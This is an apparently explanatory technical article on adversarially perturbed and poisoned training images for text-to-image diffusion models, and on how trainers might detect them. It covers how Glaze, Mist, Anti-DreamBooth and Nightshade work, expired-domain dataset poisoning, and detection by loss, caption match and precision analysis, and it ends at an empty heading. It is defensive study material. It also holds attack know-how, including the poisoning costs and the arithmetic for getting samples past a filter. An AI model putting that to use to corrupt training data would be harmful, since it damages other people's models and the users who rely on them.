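# Finding Adversarially Perturbed Images in Training Data Before Fine-Tuning a Diffusion Model

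## What a perturbed training image is and how it disrupts fine-tuning

Text-to-image models generate pictures from written descriptions. Companies train them on very large collections of captioned images. Anyone with a decent graphics card can then fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a small collection of their own so that it draws a particular person, character or painting style. Since 2022 people have used fine-tuning to copy the styles of working artists and to make fake photographs of real people, often without their permission.

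Some of those artists and photographed people now run their images through a program before posting them. The program changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that viewers hardly notice but that spoils what a model learns from the picture. Anyone who gathers images for fine-tuning may therefore unknowingly download altered ones and end up with a damaged model. Whether a trainer can find these images before fine-tuning depends on what the alteration does inside the model.

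### How a latent diffusion model works

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) described the design that Stable Diffusion, a well-known open image generator, later adopted. The design's three main parts are an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder.

The encoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent. The decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Rombach and colleagues tried compression factors from 1 to 32; a factor of 8 turns a 512 by 512 pixel image into a 64 by 64 grid. They trained the encoder and decoder together first, so that the latent keeps what people can see in an image and drops fine detail that they cannot. Both networks then stay fixed while the denoiser trains.

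Each training step of the denoiser starts with an image and its caption. The encoder turns the image into a latent $z$. The training program picks a random noise level $t$ and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into the latent:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so a low $t$ leaves the latent almost intact and a high $t$ leaves almost nothing but noise. The denoiser, a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the noise level and a numerical form of the caption, $c$. Its output $\epsilon_\theta$ is an estimate of the noise that went in. The training loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

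$$L(\theta; z, c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\big\|_2^2$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this loss small over the whole collection. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, repeatedly applies the denoiser, guided by a text prompt, and passes the final latent to the decoder.

The denoiser receives only the latent of a training image, so if the latent misrepresents the image, nothing later in training corrects the mistake. Compression into the latent probably removes many faint changes to the pixels, but the programs described below search for changes that survive it.

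### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues training with the same loss on a small new set of images. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser on a few pictures of one subject, which it ties to a rare word such as "sks". It also adds a second loss term on generic pictures so that the model can still generate other people and objects. Textual inversion leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns only a list of numbers that serves as a new word for the subject in prompts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small layers inserted among them.

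Fine-tuning a model to copy an artist's style or a person's face takes few images and little time. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on protecting artists, reports that copying a style can take as few as 20 pieces and an average of 18 minutes on an old consumer graphics card. For faces, *Anti-DreamBooth* (Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) used four photographs per person and 15 minutes on a data-centre chip.

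None of these methods normally changes the encoder. Liang and Wu (2023) suggest in *Mist* that this is because the denoiser learned to work with the latents of one fixed encoder, so retraining the encoder could degrade the results. A fixed encoder makes fine-tuning much easier to disrupt. Stable Diffusion's encoder is public, so an artist can compute in advance how it will compress a painting that someone else later downloads.

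### The perturbation and its budget

A perturbed image is an original image $x$ plus a small change $\delta$ that a program has chosen by optimisation to mislead a model:

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \eta$$

The limit $\eta$ is the perturbation budget, and the subscript $p$ indicates how the size of the change is measured. With $p=\infty$, a common choice, no single colour value may change by more than $\eta$.

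Ordinary image files store each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 allows each number to change by up to 8. A brownish pixel of (200, 120, 60) may become (208, 112, 63), which few people could tell from the original even side by side. It may not become (209, 120, 60), even though only the red value differs, because that value has changed by 9. Each of this pixel's three values therefore has 17 permitted settings. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 such values, and all of them can change at once, so there are many possible ways to disrupt fine-tuning within the budget.

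An optimised perturbation coordinates its changes to the colour values so that they all push towards one objective, while the effects of random changes of the same size are mostly unrelated. The usual search procedure, projected gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each colour value would affect the objective, moves every value one step in the direction that improves it, returns any value that has left its permitted range, and repeats. Liang and Wu, for instance, ran 100 steps of 1/255 each and limited the total change in any value to 17/255.

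A larger budget makes the effect stronger and the pattern more visible. Le and colleagues fine-tuned models on perturbed photographs and ran a face detector on the pictures the models generated. The detector found no face in 7% of the pictures when the models were trained on clean photographs, and in 8% when the budget was 0.01. The figure rose to 44% at 0.03, 63% at 0.05 (the default) and 80% at 0.15, by which point the perturbed photographs had lost a good deal of quality.

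Shan and colleagues limited the total change to an image using LPIPS, which relies on a neural network to approximate how different two images look to people, rather than capping the change to each colour value. They chose a budget of 0.05 on that scale based on a survey of 1,156 artists, more than 92% of whom would post work altered to that degree in place of the original. Nearly a third would accept a budget of 0.2, which leaves obvious marks. The common description of these changes as invisible is therefore only roughly right, and their strength varies with how much damage the artwork's owner will accept.

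### Moving the latent: Glaze and Mist

A survey by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, sorts existing methods by whether they exploit the model's encoder or its denoiser.

Glaze, the program that Shan and colleagues built for artists, works on the encoder. It first picks a target style $T$ that lies at a moderate distance from the artist's own: among 1,119 candidates in the team's tests, it chose at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. It then uses an existing model to repaint the artwork in that style, which leaves the subject and composition roughly as they were. If $\Omega(x,T)$ stands for the repainted version and $\Phi$ for the encoder, Glaze solves

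$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta| < p$$

where $p$ is now the LPIPS budget. In words, it looks for a small change to the original that makes its latent resemble the latent of the repainted version. A charcoal portrait still looks like a charcoal portrait on screen, while its latent has moved some way towards, say, an oil painting by Van Gogh. A model that trains on twenty such portraits attaches the wrong style to the artist's name.

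Because the repainted version keeps the original's content, Glaze can use its perturbation budget to change the style. Earlier tools that hid faces from recognition software shifted every feature of an image. Shan and colleagues tried two of them, Fawkes and LowKey, against style copying, and both performed poorly even with highly visible changes. A face recogniser needs to retain little except identity, but an image generator's latent has to hold enough to rebuild the whole picture, so moving it takes more of the budget. Even a partial shift can be enough, since a generator's output varies continuously and a half-moved latent gives a muddle of two styles. With Stable Diffusion, 93% of artists' ratings judged the protection successful at the standard budget, against under 5% for unaltered art.

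Mist, which Liang and Wu released as an open tool, does something blunter to the encoder. It pulls every image towards the latent of one fixed target picture $y$, by default a dense repeating pattern of the word "MIST":

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\mathcal{E}(y) - \mathcal{E}(x+\delta)\big\|_2$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is again the encoder. High-contrast targets worked best, and an all-black target worked worst of the four that Liang and Wu tried. In its default mode, Mist optimizes this objective and increases the denoiser's training loss at the same time.

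Liang and Wu compared the modes in a small test on Van Gogh paintings, with 50 generated images per condition. They scored each result by its Fréchet distance from the source paintings, where a higher number means a worse imitation. Under DreamBooth, unaltered paintings scored 274, the encoder objective alone 393, the denoiser objective alone 376, and the default mixture 445. Under textual inversion, the denoiser objective disrupted imitation more than the encoder objective (466 against 419), and the default mixture disrupted it least of the three (371). Their explanation is that textual inversion never changes the denoiser, so the perturbation is applied to the same network it was computed against, while DreamBooth changes the denoiser during training, which makes the perturbation less effective.

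### Raising the training loss: Anti-DreamBooth

Le and colleagues took on that moving target directly. Their aim was to protect people's faces, and the objective in Anti-DreamBooth concerns the model as it will be after it has trained on the perturbed photographs:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta^*; x) \quad \text{where } \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L_{db}\big(\theta;\, x^{(i)}+\delta^{(i)}\big)$$

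$L$ is the ordinary denoising loss from above, and $L_{db}$ is DreamBooth's version with its extra term. The weights $\theta^*$ are those a stranger would get by fine-tuning on the perturbed set. The perturbation should make that fine-tuned model as bad as possible at reconstructing clean photographs of the person. The model fits the perturbed photographs closely, but what it learns from them does not carry over to the real face.

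Nobody can solve this exactly, because every candidate $\delta$ would require a complete fine-tuning run. Le and colleagues approximated it by alternating between two models. Each round fine-tunes a temporary copy of the main model on clean reference photographs and uses the copy to adjust $\delta$ so that the loss rises. It then trains the main model briefly on the perturbed photographs. A simpler variant uses one model, trained on clean photographs and never updated. On one face collection, 63% of the generated pictures had no detectable face with the alternating version, compared with 56% with the simpler one. On another, the figures were 31% and 34%, so alternating helps less than the theory would suggest. Forty people also judged sets of six generated pictures. On average they called 4.72 of the six good when the training photographs were clean and 0.42 when they were perturbed.

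They also tried to steer the denoiser towards a chosen target picture, as Glaze and Mist do with the encoder. This failed almost completely. On the first collection, the share of faceless pictures stayed at 7%, the same as with no perturbation. Peng and colleagues cite later work that may help to explain why the encoder is easier to attack. In that work, direct attacks on the diffusion process in the latent space had little effect even with larger perturbation budgets, which led the researchers to conclude that the denoiser is fairly robust and the encoder is the weak point.

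The objective used to perturb an image matters a good deal for detection. Anti-DreamBooth's objective favors images with a high denoising loss, at least under the model used to produce them. Glaze's objective doesn't include that loss, so a Glazed painting may have a quite ordinary denoising loss.

The person who perturbs an image also does not need to know exactly which model a stranger will use. Le and colleagues computed perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned version 2.1 on the perturbed images, and 62% of the pictures it generated still had no detectable face. Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against a commercial style-copying service whose model they did not know, and artists rated the protection successful in over 92% of cases. However, these tests only covered models similar to those of 2022 and 2023, and a very different encoder might respond differently.

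### Nightshade: a correct caption on a misleading latent

Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth all protect something particular, an artist's style or a person's face. Nightshade, from the same University of Chicago group as Glaze, goes after the meaning of ordinary words. As Peng and colleagues describe it, the program picks a concept unrelated to the one in the image, generates a set of pictures of that unrelated concept, selects one of them, $x_a$, and minimises the difference between its representation and that of the perturbed image:

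$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - \mathcal{E}(x_a)\big\| \quad \text{within the budget}$$

Suppose that $x$ is a photograph of a car and $x_a$ is a picture of a cow. The perturbed photograph still shows a car, and its caption, "a photo of a car", is still accurate. But the denoiser receives a latent that resembles a cow, paired with the word "car". After training on enough such pairs, the model associates the word "car" with cows. In one attack on the SDXL version of Stable Diffusion, the poisoned model generated a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car, and about 50 optimised images gave a high probability of success.

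A poisoned sample is any training example that someone made to corrupt what a model learns. An easier way to make one than Nightshade's is to mislabel a picture, for example by posting an ordinary photograph of a cow with the caption "car". But a person who looks at the picture and reads the caption will notice the mismatch, and a program that compares the two may detect it. In a Nightshade pair, the caption matches what a person sees in the picture, but the pixels encode to a latent that does not.

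A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a chosen pattern or phrase sets off. For example, a model might draw normally until an odd string of characters appears in the prompt. The attacker plants the backdoor through training data and keeps the trigger secret, so the model's owner may never notice anything wrong. Nightshade has no secret trigger, so anyone who asks for a car gets the cow. An attacker could also use perturbed images to plant a backdoor. The categories can overlap in this way because "perturbed" describes how somebody made the image, while "backdoor" describes what the trained model does afterwards.

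### Who perturbs images, and with what

Artists are the largest known group of people who perturb their images. Most of them find customers by showing work online, which also gives imitators their training data. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, 97% of artists expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Over 95% posted their work online, and of those, 53% had cut back or expected to. Glaze offered them a way to keep posting. The University of Chicago researchers say they built it partly because legal and regulatory remedies can take years and might come too late. Glaze and Nightshade together have been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

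People who want to protect their faces worry instead about fake news pictures and humiliating or obscene images of themselves. Le and colleagues hoped that social media companies, with lawmakers' support, would eventually perturb every uploaded photograph. If that happened, most portraits on those sites would be perturbed.

An attacker who wants a popular model to draw a rival's product badly, or to attach one politician's face to another's name, could run the same Nightshade-style optimisation with a different $x_a$. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* calls Nightshade a poison attack and advises artists not to mark images as Nightshaded, because trainers could then easily find them and filter them out. A trainer therefore cannot count on labels, and cannot tell from the pixels whether an artist or a saboteur changed them. The terminology can also be confusing, because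 Peng and colleagues call the owner of the images the defender and the person who trains on them the attacker, while work on poisoned data usually reverses these roles.

The problem began with Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which date from 2023, and Nightshade, which became available in January 2024. Glaze was changed in version 2.1 in response to a published attack on its protection, and by November 2026 the University of Chicago's *Glaze* site offered version 2.2 for Windows. The University of Chicago team says the attack's impact varies with the artist and style. Whether such protections survive ordinary image processing is a separate dispute. Nightshade has changed less. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) page still listed version 1.0 for Windows and a bug fix, 1.0.2, for Macs, both from early 2024.

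That page also recommends that artists who fear imitation apply Nightshade first and then Glaze, because Nightshade alone does not protect a style. A single file may therefore carry two perturbations with different objectives. There are also many academic variants. Peng and colleagues list sixteen methods up to the end of 2024, most of which refine the two approaches above. For example, MetaCloak optimises the perturbation over transformed copies of the image so that it still works after simple processing, and SimAC focuses on the noise levels at which a perturbation does the most harm.

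### Small sets and large collections

How much damage these images do, and how a trainer might find them, depends on the kind of collection in which they turn up.

In a small fine-tuning set, nearly every image may be perturbed. The trainer collects a handful of pictures of one person or by one artist, often from a single account, and the owner of that account may have run all of them through the same program. Le and colleagues tested what happens when some clean photographs slip in. They kept the total at four and varied the mixture:

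| Perturbed photographs | Clean photographs | Generated pictures with no detectable face | Similarity to the real person's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

One perturbed photograph among four does almost no harm by these measures, and two do a fair amount. Because the total stayed fixed, we can't separate the harm of a perturbed photograph from the benefit of an extra clean one using these figures. The table also doesn't cover a trainer who removes the perturbed photographs without replacing them.

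Shan and colleagues report a much slower decline for Glaze. When only a quarter of an artist's training pieces were perturbed, artists still judged the protection successful in 87% of their ratings, compared with 93% when all the pieces were perturbed. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from how they measured success. Le and colleagues counted faces by machine, whereas Shan and colleagues asked artists whether an imitation had failed, and the artists counted a poor-quality picture as a failure even when traces of the style remained. The studies also used different tools and training sets of different sizes, so a proportion of perturbed images that is safe in one may not be safe in the other.

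In large scraped collections, by contrast, perturbed images can be only a small part of the data. LAION, the source of much of Stable Diffusion's training data, contains about five billion images from three billion web pages, and according to Shan and colleagues, its collectors typically removed only images with very short or poorly matching captions. Even if each of the nine million program downloads had led to ten perturbed images in a new collection of that size, they would make up less than 2% of it. Nightshade can do harm at such low shares because it targets one concept at a time, and even a huge collection may contain relatively few images of a given concept.

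A detector can compare a suspicious image with the clean majority in such a collection. A trainer with four photographs from one protected account has no clean majority to use for comparison, and the four may be consistent with one another even though all of them are perturbed.

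## Why people cannot check a large dataset by eye, and how accurate a filter must be

Looking through a large image collection for perturbed images before training takes far too long, and people miss the fainter changes in a collection of any size. An automatic filter is much faster, but perturbed images can be so rare that most of the images it flags are clean, even if its error rate is low.

### How long it would take

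A reviewer who spends five seconds on each image would need about 1,390 hours to check one million images, or roughly 35 forty-hour weeks. This is tedious but feasible, since twenty people could finish in under two weeks.

Web-scale datasets are too large for people to check by eye. *LAION-5B* (2022) introduced a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. Reviewing each pair for five seconds would take 8.1 million hours, or about 4,060 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The 2.32 billion pairs with English captions alone would take that person about 1,600 years. At $15 an hour, one pass through the whole dataset would cost about $122 million, not including any checks of the reviewers' judgements.

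LAION, the organisation that compiled the dataset, removed links to suspected child abuse images from it without having anyone look through billions of pictures. Child protection groups supplied lists of known links and image hashes (short codes computed from a file that work like fingerprints), and a program found 2,236 matches. The cleaned version still has 5,526,641,167 pairs, which would take about 3,840 years to view. Trainers have no such list for perturbed images, and artists keep making new ones.

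### What people can see

Several experiments have tested whether people notice adversarial perturbations, though mostly ones that target image classifiers. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds in five versions: one clean, and four with perturbation budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants said whether each picture had been perturbed. They almost always missed the weakest changes, but caught most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

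These conditions were much easier than a real search. The participants had just seen examples of clean and perturbed pictures, they saw every bird five times, and four out of five pictures were perturbed. Someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have caught every perturbed picture, so the 80% figure is hard to interpret without the share of clean pictures that people wrongly suspected. Redgrave and Czajka give that share only in a graph. It was probably fairly low, since people rarely suspected the weakest perturbations and are unlikely to have suspected clean pictures much more often. But even a 5% error rate on clean pictures would be a serious problem in a large collection.

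In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) showed 35 participants 240 pairs of pictures each, with each pair side by side for five seconds, and asked whether the two were identical. Participants almost always recognised identical pairs. When they compared an original with a copy carrying an ordinary perturbation, they answered "identical" less than half the time. They gave that answer more than half the time when the changes were concentrated in busy, detailed parts of the picture. Checking a dataset is harder because the reviewer normally has no original to compare with. However, Göpfert and colleagues remark that anyone who looks at a number of examples soon learns the typical patterns, so a trained reviewer might do better than their volunteers.

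When the changes are small enough, people cannot detect them even by comparing two images. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), participants saw two pictures one after the other and judged whether they were exactly the same. The perturbations were very small and targeted sites in the visual part of the brain. Participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

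No published study appears to have tested whether people can pick Glazed or Nightshaded images out of a mixed collection. The closest is the survey by Shan and colleagues, which measured whether artists would post Glazed work. An artist may well notice a change and still be willing to post the work.

The changes these tools make may be easier to spot than the classifier experiments suggest. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (Ahn, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) found that protecting a style takes stronger and more widespread changes than fooling a classifier, and that existing methods leave visible traces. Researchers still test protections at high strengths. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) compares methods at 12/255, and Mist's default was 17/255. If the bird results carry over, a careful viewer would notice many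 changes of this strength.

The visibility of a perturbation also depends on the picture, because people notice noise much more in smooth areas than in textured ones, as Ahn and colleagues point out. The University of Chicago team says that Glaze's changes show more on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and Creative Bloq's *It's a watershed moment* quotes the same warning about Nightshade. The team also says that Glaze 2.0 greatly reduced this problem, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that on one cartoonist's work, version 2.0 left more visible marks than version 1.1.1, spread evenly over the picture. One cartoonist is not much evidence, but the disagreement suggests that flat-coloured art is still difficult to alter invisibly. A reviewer has a reasonable chance of spotting a perturbation in a cartoon, but a poor chance in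 a thickly textured oil painting. Even on a cartoon, faint blotches may only come from heavy file compression.

Newer methods make the reviewer's job harder. Impasto, a program by Ahn and colleagues, weakens the perturbation where people would notice it and strengthens it elsewhere. In one comparison, this kind of adjustment cut a standard measure of visible difference from 0.212 to 0.169, while the score for disrupting imitation fell only from 299 to 281. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes Patina, a program that instead adjusts the strength for each artwork. It predicts how much protection each available setting would give and picks the weakest that should suffice. Kang, Park and colleagues counted an artwork as protected once about half of the imitations had lost its style or were too distorted to use. By one measure of style, protecting 90%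 of artworks took an average change of 0.225 on the LPIPS scale with a single setting for all of them, and 0.110 with Patina.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are plainly visible. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect as well, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn. Targets turn up well under 1% of the time in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Poisoned images can be rarer still. If a million images include 300 of them, a reviewer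 who spends five seconds on each image comes across one about every four and a half hours.

### How few samples do harm, and what they cost to plant

Missing even a small number of perturbed images can matter, because a Nightshade attack requires few of them. About 50 were usually enough to make SDXL draw cows when prompted for cars. The damage also spreads to related concepts, and attacking a moderate number of separate prompts can leave a model unable to generate proper images for any prompt. The number of images needed presumably rises with the number of clean pictures of the same concept in the training data.

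An attacker also has to get the images into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to guarantee this. LAION publishes its datasets as lists of links and captions, and each trainer downloads the pictures later. By then, some of the linked domain names have expired. Anyone can buy one and put a different picture at the old address, and whoever downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new picture with the old caption.

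In 2023, Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset they studied for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of about 400 million pairs, that is about 40,000 images. New datasets have this weakness too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

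The attacker cannot change the captions, but this is probably a minor obstacle for a Nightshade-style attack, because they could buy domains whose captions mention cars and put perturbed photographs of cars there. Carlini and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose suitable captions, replaced 1,000 of the images (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model that matches pictures to text. The model then gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases. They also tried to make a safety filter reject a harmless picture, and succeeded over 90% of the time. They didn't test an image generator, so these figures show how small an effective share can be, but not what it would take to corrupt Stable Diffusion.

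Over six months, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned in this way. They searched for signs that anyone had done it and found none. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the check the researchers recommended, which compares each downloaded file with a hash recorded earlier. This catches a picture that somebody replaces after the dataset is published, but not a painting that the artist had already Glazed when the collector found it.

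People who only fine-tune models are also exposed. Carlini and colleagues found that trainers rarely download the billion-image datasets whole and mostly take smaller subsets from them. Someone who extracts only the pictures of cars also extracts all the poisoned car pictures, which make up a much larger share of the subset than of the full dataset.

### How accurate a filter must be

A detector scores each image and flags those beyond a threshold, so people don't have to view every image. One kind of scan, which looks for outliers, processes a web dataset in about 15 minutes. Three measures determine how useful the flags are. Recall is the share of poisoned images that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, and it matters most to a trainer who has a list of flagged images.

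Precision follows from the other two measures and from how common the poison is. Take $N$ images, of which a share $\pi$ are poisoned, and a detector with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$. It correctly flags $r\pi N$ poisoned samples and wrongly flags $f(1-\pi)N$ clean images. The number of images cancels out, which leaves

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that a million images include 300 poisoned samples, and that the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 270 of the 300. It also flags 1% of the 999,700 clean images, which is 9,997. Out of 10,267 flags, 270 are correct, so precision is 2.6%, or about one in 38. The same detector does much better when poison is more common:

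| Poisoned samples per million images | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 9,997 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The formula also applies to human reviewers. A reviewer who caught 80% of the 300 perturbed images and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would produce 240 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones.

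Low precision is usually tolerable if the trainer drops every flagged image, because this removes about 1% of the clean images, which a large collection can usually spare. The loss is more serious if the false flags fall mainly on one kind of picture, such as flat-coloured cartoons, because the model may be trained on too few of them. Low precision is also a problem when somebody has to investigate each flag or write to the image's owner.

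At the same recall, the detector in the example would need a false positive rate of about 0.027% for half of its flags to be correct, and 0.003% for 90% to be correct. Rates that low are hard to measure. If a detector flags none of $n$ clean test images, we can be 95% confident only that its true false positive rate is below about $3/n$. A detector that flags none of 1,000 clean images could therefore still have a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false flags in a million images and a precision of 8%. Showing that the rate is below 0.003% would take about 100,000 clean images with no false flags.

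A trainer can also run two detectors and treat an image as poisoned only if both flag it. If each had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag 243 of the 300 poisoned images and only about 100 clean ones. Precision would rise to 71%. In practice the mistakes will often overlap, because a picture that is odd in one respect tends to be odd in others.

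The pair of detectors also misses 57 poisoned samples, whereas the single detector misses 30. If roughly 50 are enough to do the damage, only the single detector keeps the model safe in this example. An attacker who knows about the filter can also plant more samples. Getting 50 past a detector with recall $r$ takes about $50/(1-r)$, which is 500 at a recall of 90% and 5,000 at 99%. At the prices Carlini and colleagues found, even 5,000 images may be affordable, although the attacker would need enough expired links with suitable captions. High recall therefore matters more against a determined attacker than against artists who are only protecting their own work, since the artists don't choose how many images to perturb based on the filter.

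### Sets small enough to check by hand

Many people fine-tune a model on about twenty images, which is few enough to check by eye. At five seconds each, this takes under two minutes, and even at five minutes each it takes less than two hours. But the extra time doesn't make a faint perturbation visible, especially in a textured painting with no original to compare. A trainer who looks carefully may catch a heavily Glazed cartoon and still miss subtler changes in the other nineteen pictures.

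Precision is less of a worry here, because perturbed images can make up most or all of a small set. The number of flags can also help the trainer tell whether the set was perturbed. With a false positive rate of 1%, only about one in a thousand sets of twenty clean images would produce three or more flags. If all twenty images were perturbed, even a detector with a recall of 50% would almost always produce at least three. This assumes that the detector's errors on different images are independent, which may not be true for one artist's work. If it wrongly flags one flat-coloured drawing, it may flag all twenty.

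Counting flagged images doesn't help someone who trains on a single picture. Kang and colleagues study this case because one artwork is enough for a model to reproduce its style. If the detector misses the perturbation in that artwork, the trainer gets no warning that the whole training set is perturbed.

### What people can still do with flagged images

People are much better at judging where an image came from than at judging its pixels. For example, Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks in CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. They used a program to find domains whose images and owners had both changed since the dataset's release. Among domains with more than ten images, the program found one whose new images looked different. The researchers investigated and found that a speculator had bought the domain and was answering every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison,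 which counted any change to the file, found two more domains. In both cases, the registration had lapsed but the owner was the same, and the images had only been saved again in a different form.

When researchers checked LAION-400M a second time, about 183 million images had changed. They looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious. Looking at all 183 million images for five seconds each would have taken more than 250,000 hours.

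A reviewer could treat a detector's flags in the same way. At five seconds each, the 10,267 flagged images in the example take about 14 hours to review. Five seconds is enough to notice a cow with the caption "car", or obvious artifacts in a smooth background. A list of the images' source websites and accounts may be even more useful, since a cluster of flags from one recently sold domain deserves a closer look.

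Reviewers should be more reluctant to put a flagged image back just because it looks normal, since a Nightshaded photograph of a car is supposed to look normal. Even if every perturbation were visible, only 2.6% of the flagged images would be poisoned, so reviewers would still be looking for rare targets. If they missed 30% of them, as people did in the search experiment when targets appeared in 1% of images, they would return 81 poisoned samples to the training set. Together with the 30 that the detector missed, the set would contain 111 poisoned samples, compared with 30 if the trainer had dropped every flagged image without review.

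## Detecting poisoned samples by training loss, caption match and gradients

The 90% recall in that example was an assumption. The first measurements on Nightshade images came from the program's creators, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), and the best recall they found was only a little over half as high. In *Nightshade*, they made 300 poisoned samples for each concept they attacked, then tried several checks that a trainer could run on the data. They assumed that the trainer knew their method, which should have made the samples easier to catch.

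They also had an interest in the outcome. They propose Nightshade as a way for copyright owners to deter trainers who ignore their wishes, and it would be much less useful if a simple filter could remove it. Their results date from 2023 and 2024 and cover only the checks they chose. LightShed, the detector that *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied to Glazed and Nightshaded images, later detected Nightshade by reconstructing the perturbation.

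### High training loss

The trainer can run each image and its caption through a model already trained on clean data, compute the denoising loss, and drop the pairs with the highest loss. This might work because the model should predict the noise poorly when a photograph altered by Nightshade gives it a cow-like latent with the word "car".

With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, the filter caught 47% of the 300 poisoned samples. The remaining 159 are about three times the number that usually corrupts a concept in SDXL.

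Shan and colleagues attribute the failure to the variety and noise of web collections, in which many clean pairs have a high loss too. Dropping these pairs would also remove unusual pictures that help a model learn to draw unusual things.

The loss also mixes two things together: how hard a picture is to denoise, and how well the caption fits it. A crowded street with an accurate caption may have a higher loss than a simple picture with a misleading latent. A trainer could try to separate the two by computing the loss twice, once with the caption $c$ and once with an empty caption $\varnothing$:

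$$\Delta = L(\theta; z, c) - L(\theta; z, \varnothing)$$

The difficulty of the picture should largely cancel out in $\Delta$. An accurate caption should lower the loss and make $\Delta$ negative, but the word "car" should lower the loss less when the latent resembles a cow. This is an inference from how the loss works and would need testing on real Nightshade images.

### Captions that do not fit the picture

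Trainers already use alignment models to remove badly captioned images. The best known is CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image $x$ and a text $c$ into lists of numbers, $f(x)$ and $g(c)$, that a program can compare directly. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between them:

$$s(x,c) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(c)\|}$$

A photograph of a cow with the caption "car" gets a low caption-match score. A filter based on this score detected such mislabelled pairs with 91% precision and 89% recall, but its precision fell to 63% and its recall to 47% on Nightshade samples.

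An alignment model learns to match pictures with descriptions, so its output depends mainly on high-level content, such as whether there is a car. The generator's encoder has to keep enough fine detail for the decoder to rebuild the picture. Nightshade optimises its changes against the encoder, and they have little effect on the alignment model. Shan and colleagues suggest that a trainer might build an alignment model that does respond to the changes, but they did not try it.

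Other perturbations do affect CLIP. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied perturbations that, like Anti-DreamBooth's, raise a model's loss during fine-tuning. The researchers compared clean and perturbed portraits with descriptions of a person, and found that the perturbed ones had moved well away from the "person" region of CLIP's output. When CLIP sorted the portraits into "person" and "noise", it was more likely to label the perturbed ones "noise".

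This difference makes sense because Nightshade pushes an image towards another ordinary subject in one particular encoder, while the loss-raising methods have no such target. The Nightshade result may therefore be too pessimistic for someone who fine-tunes on a few portraits, since sorting four photographs into "person" and "noise" doesn't require a clean majority for comparison. However, Liu and colleagues used the shift to explain why fine-tuning fails, and a trainer would still need to know how often clean but grainy photographs are sorted into "noise".

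### What the precision figures leave out

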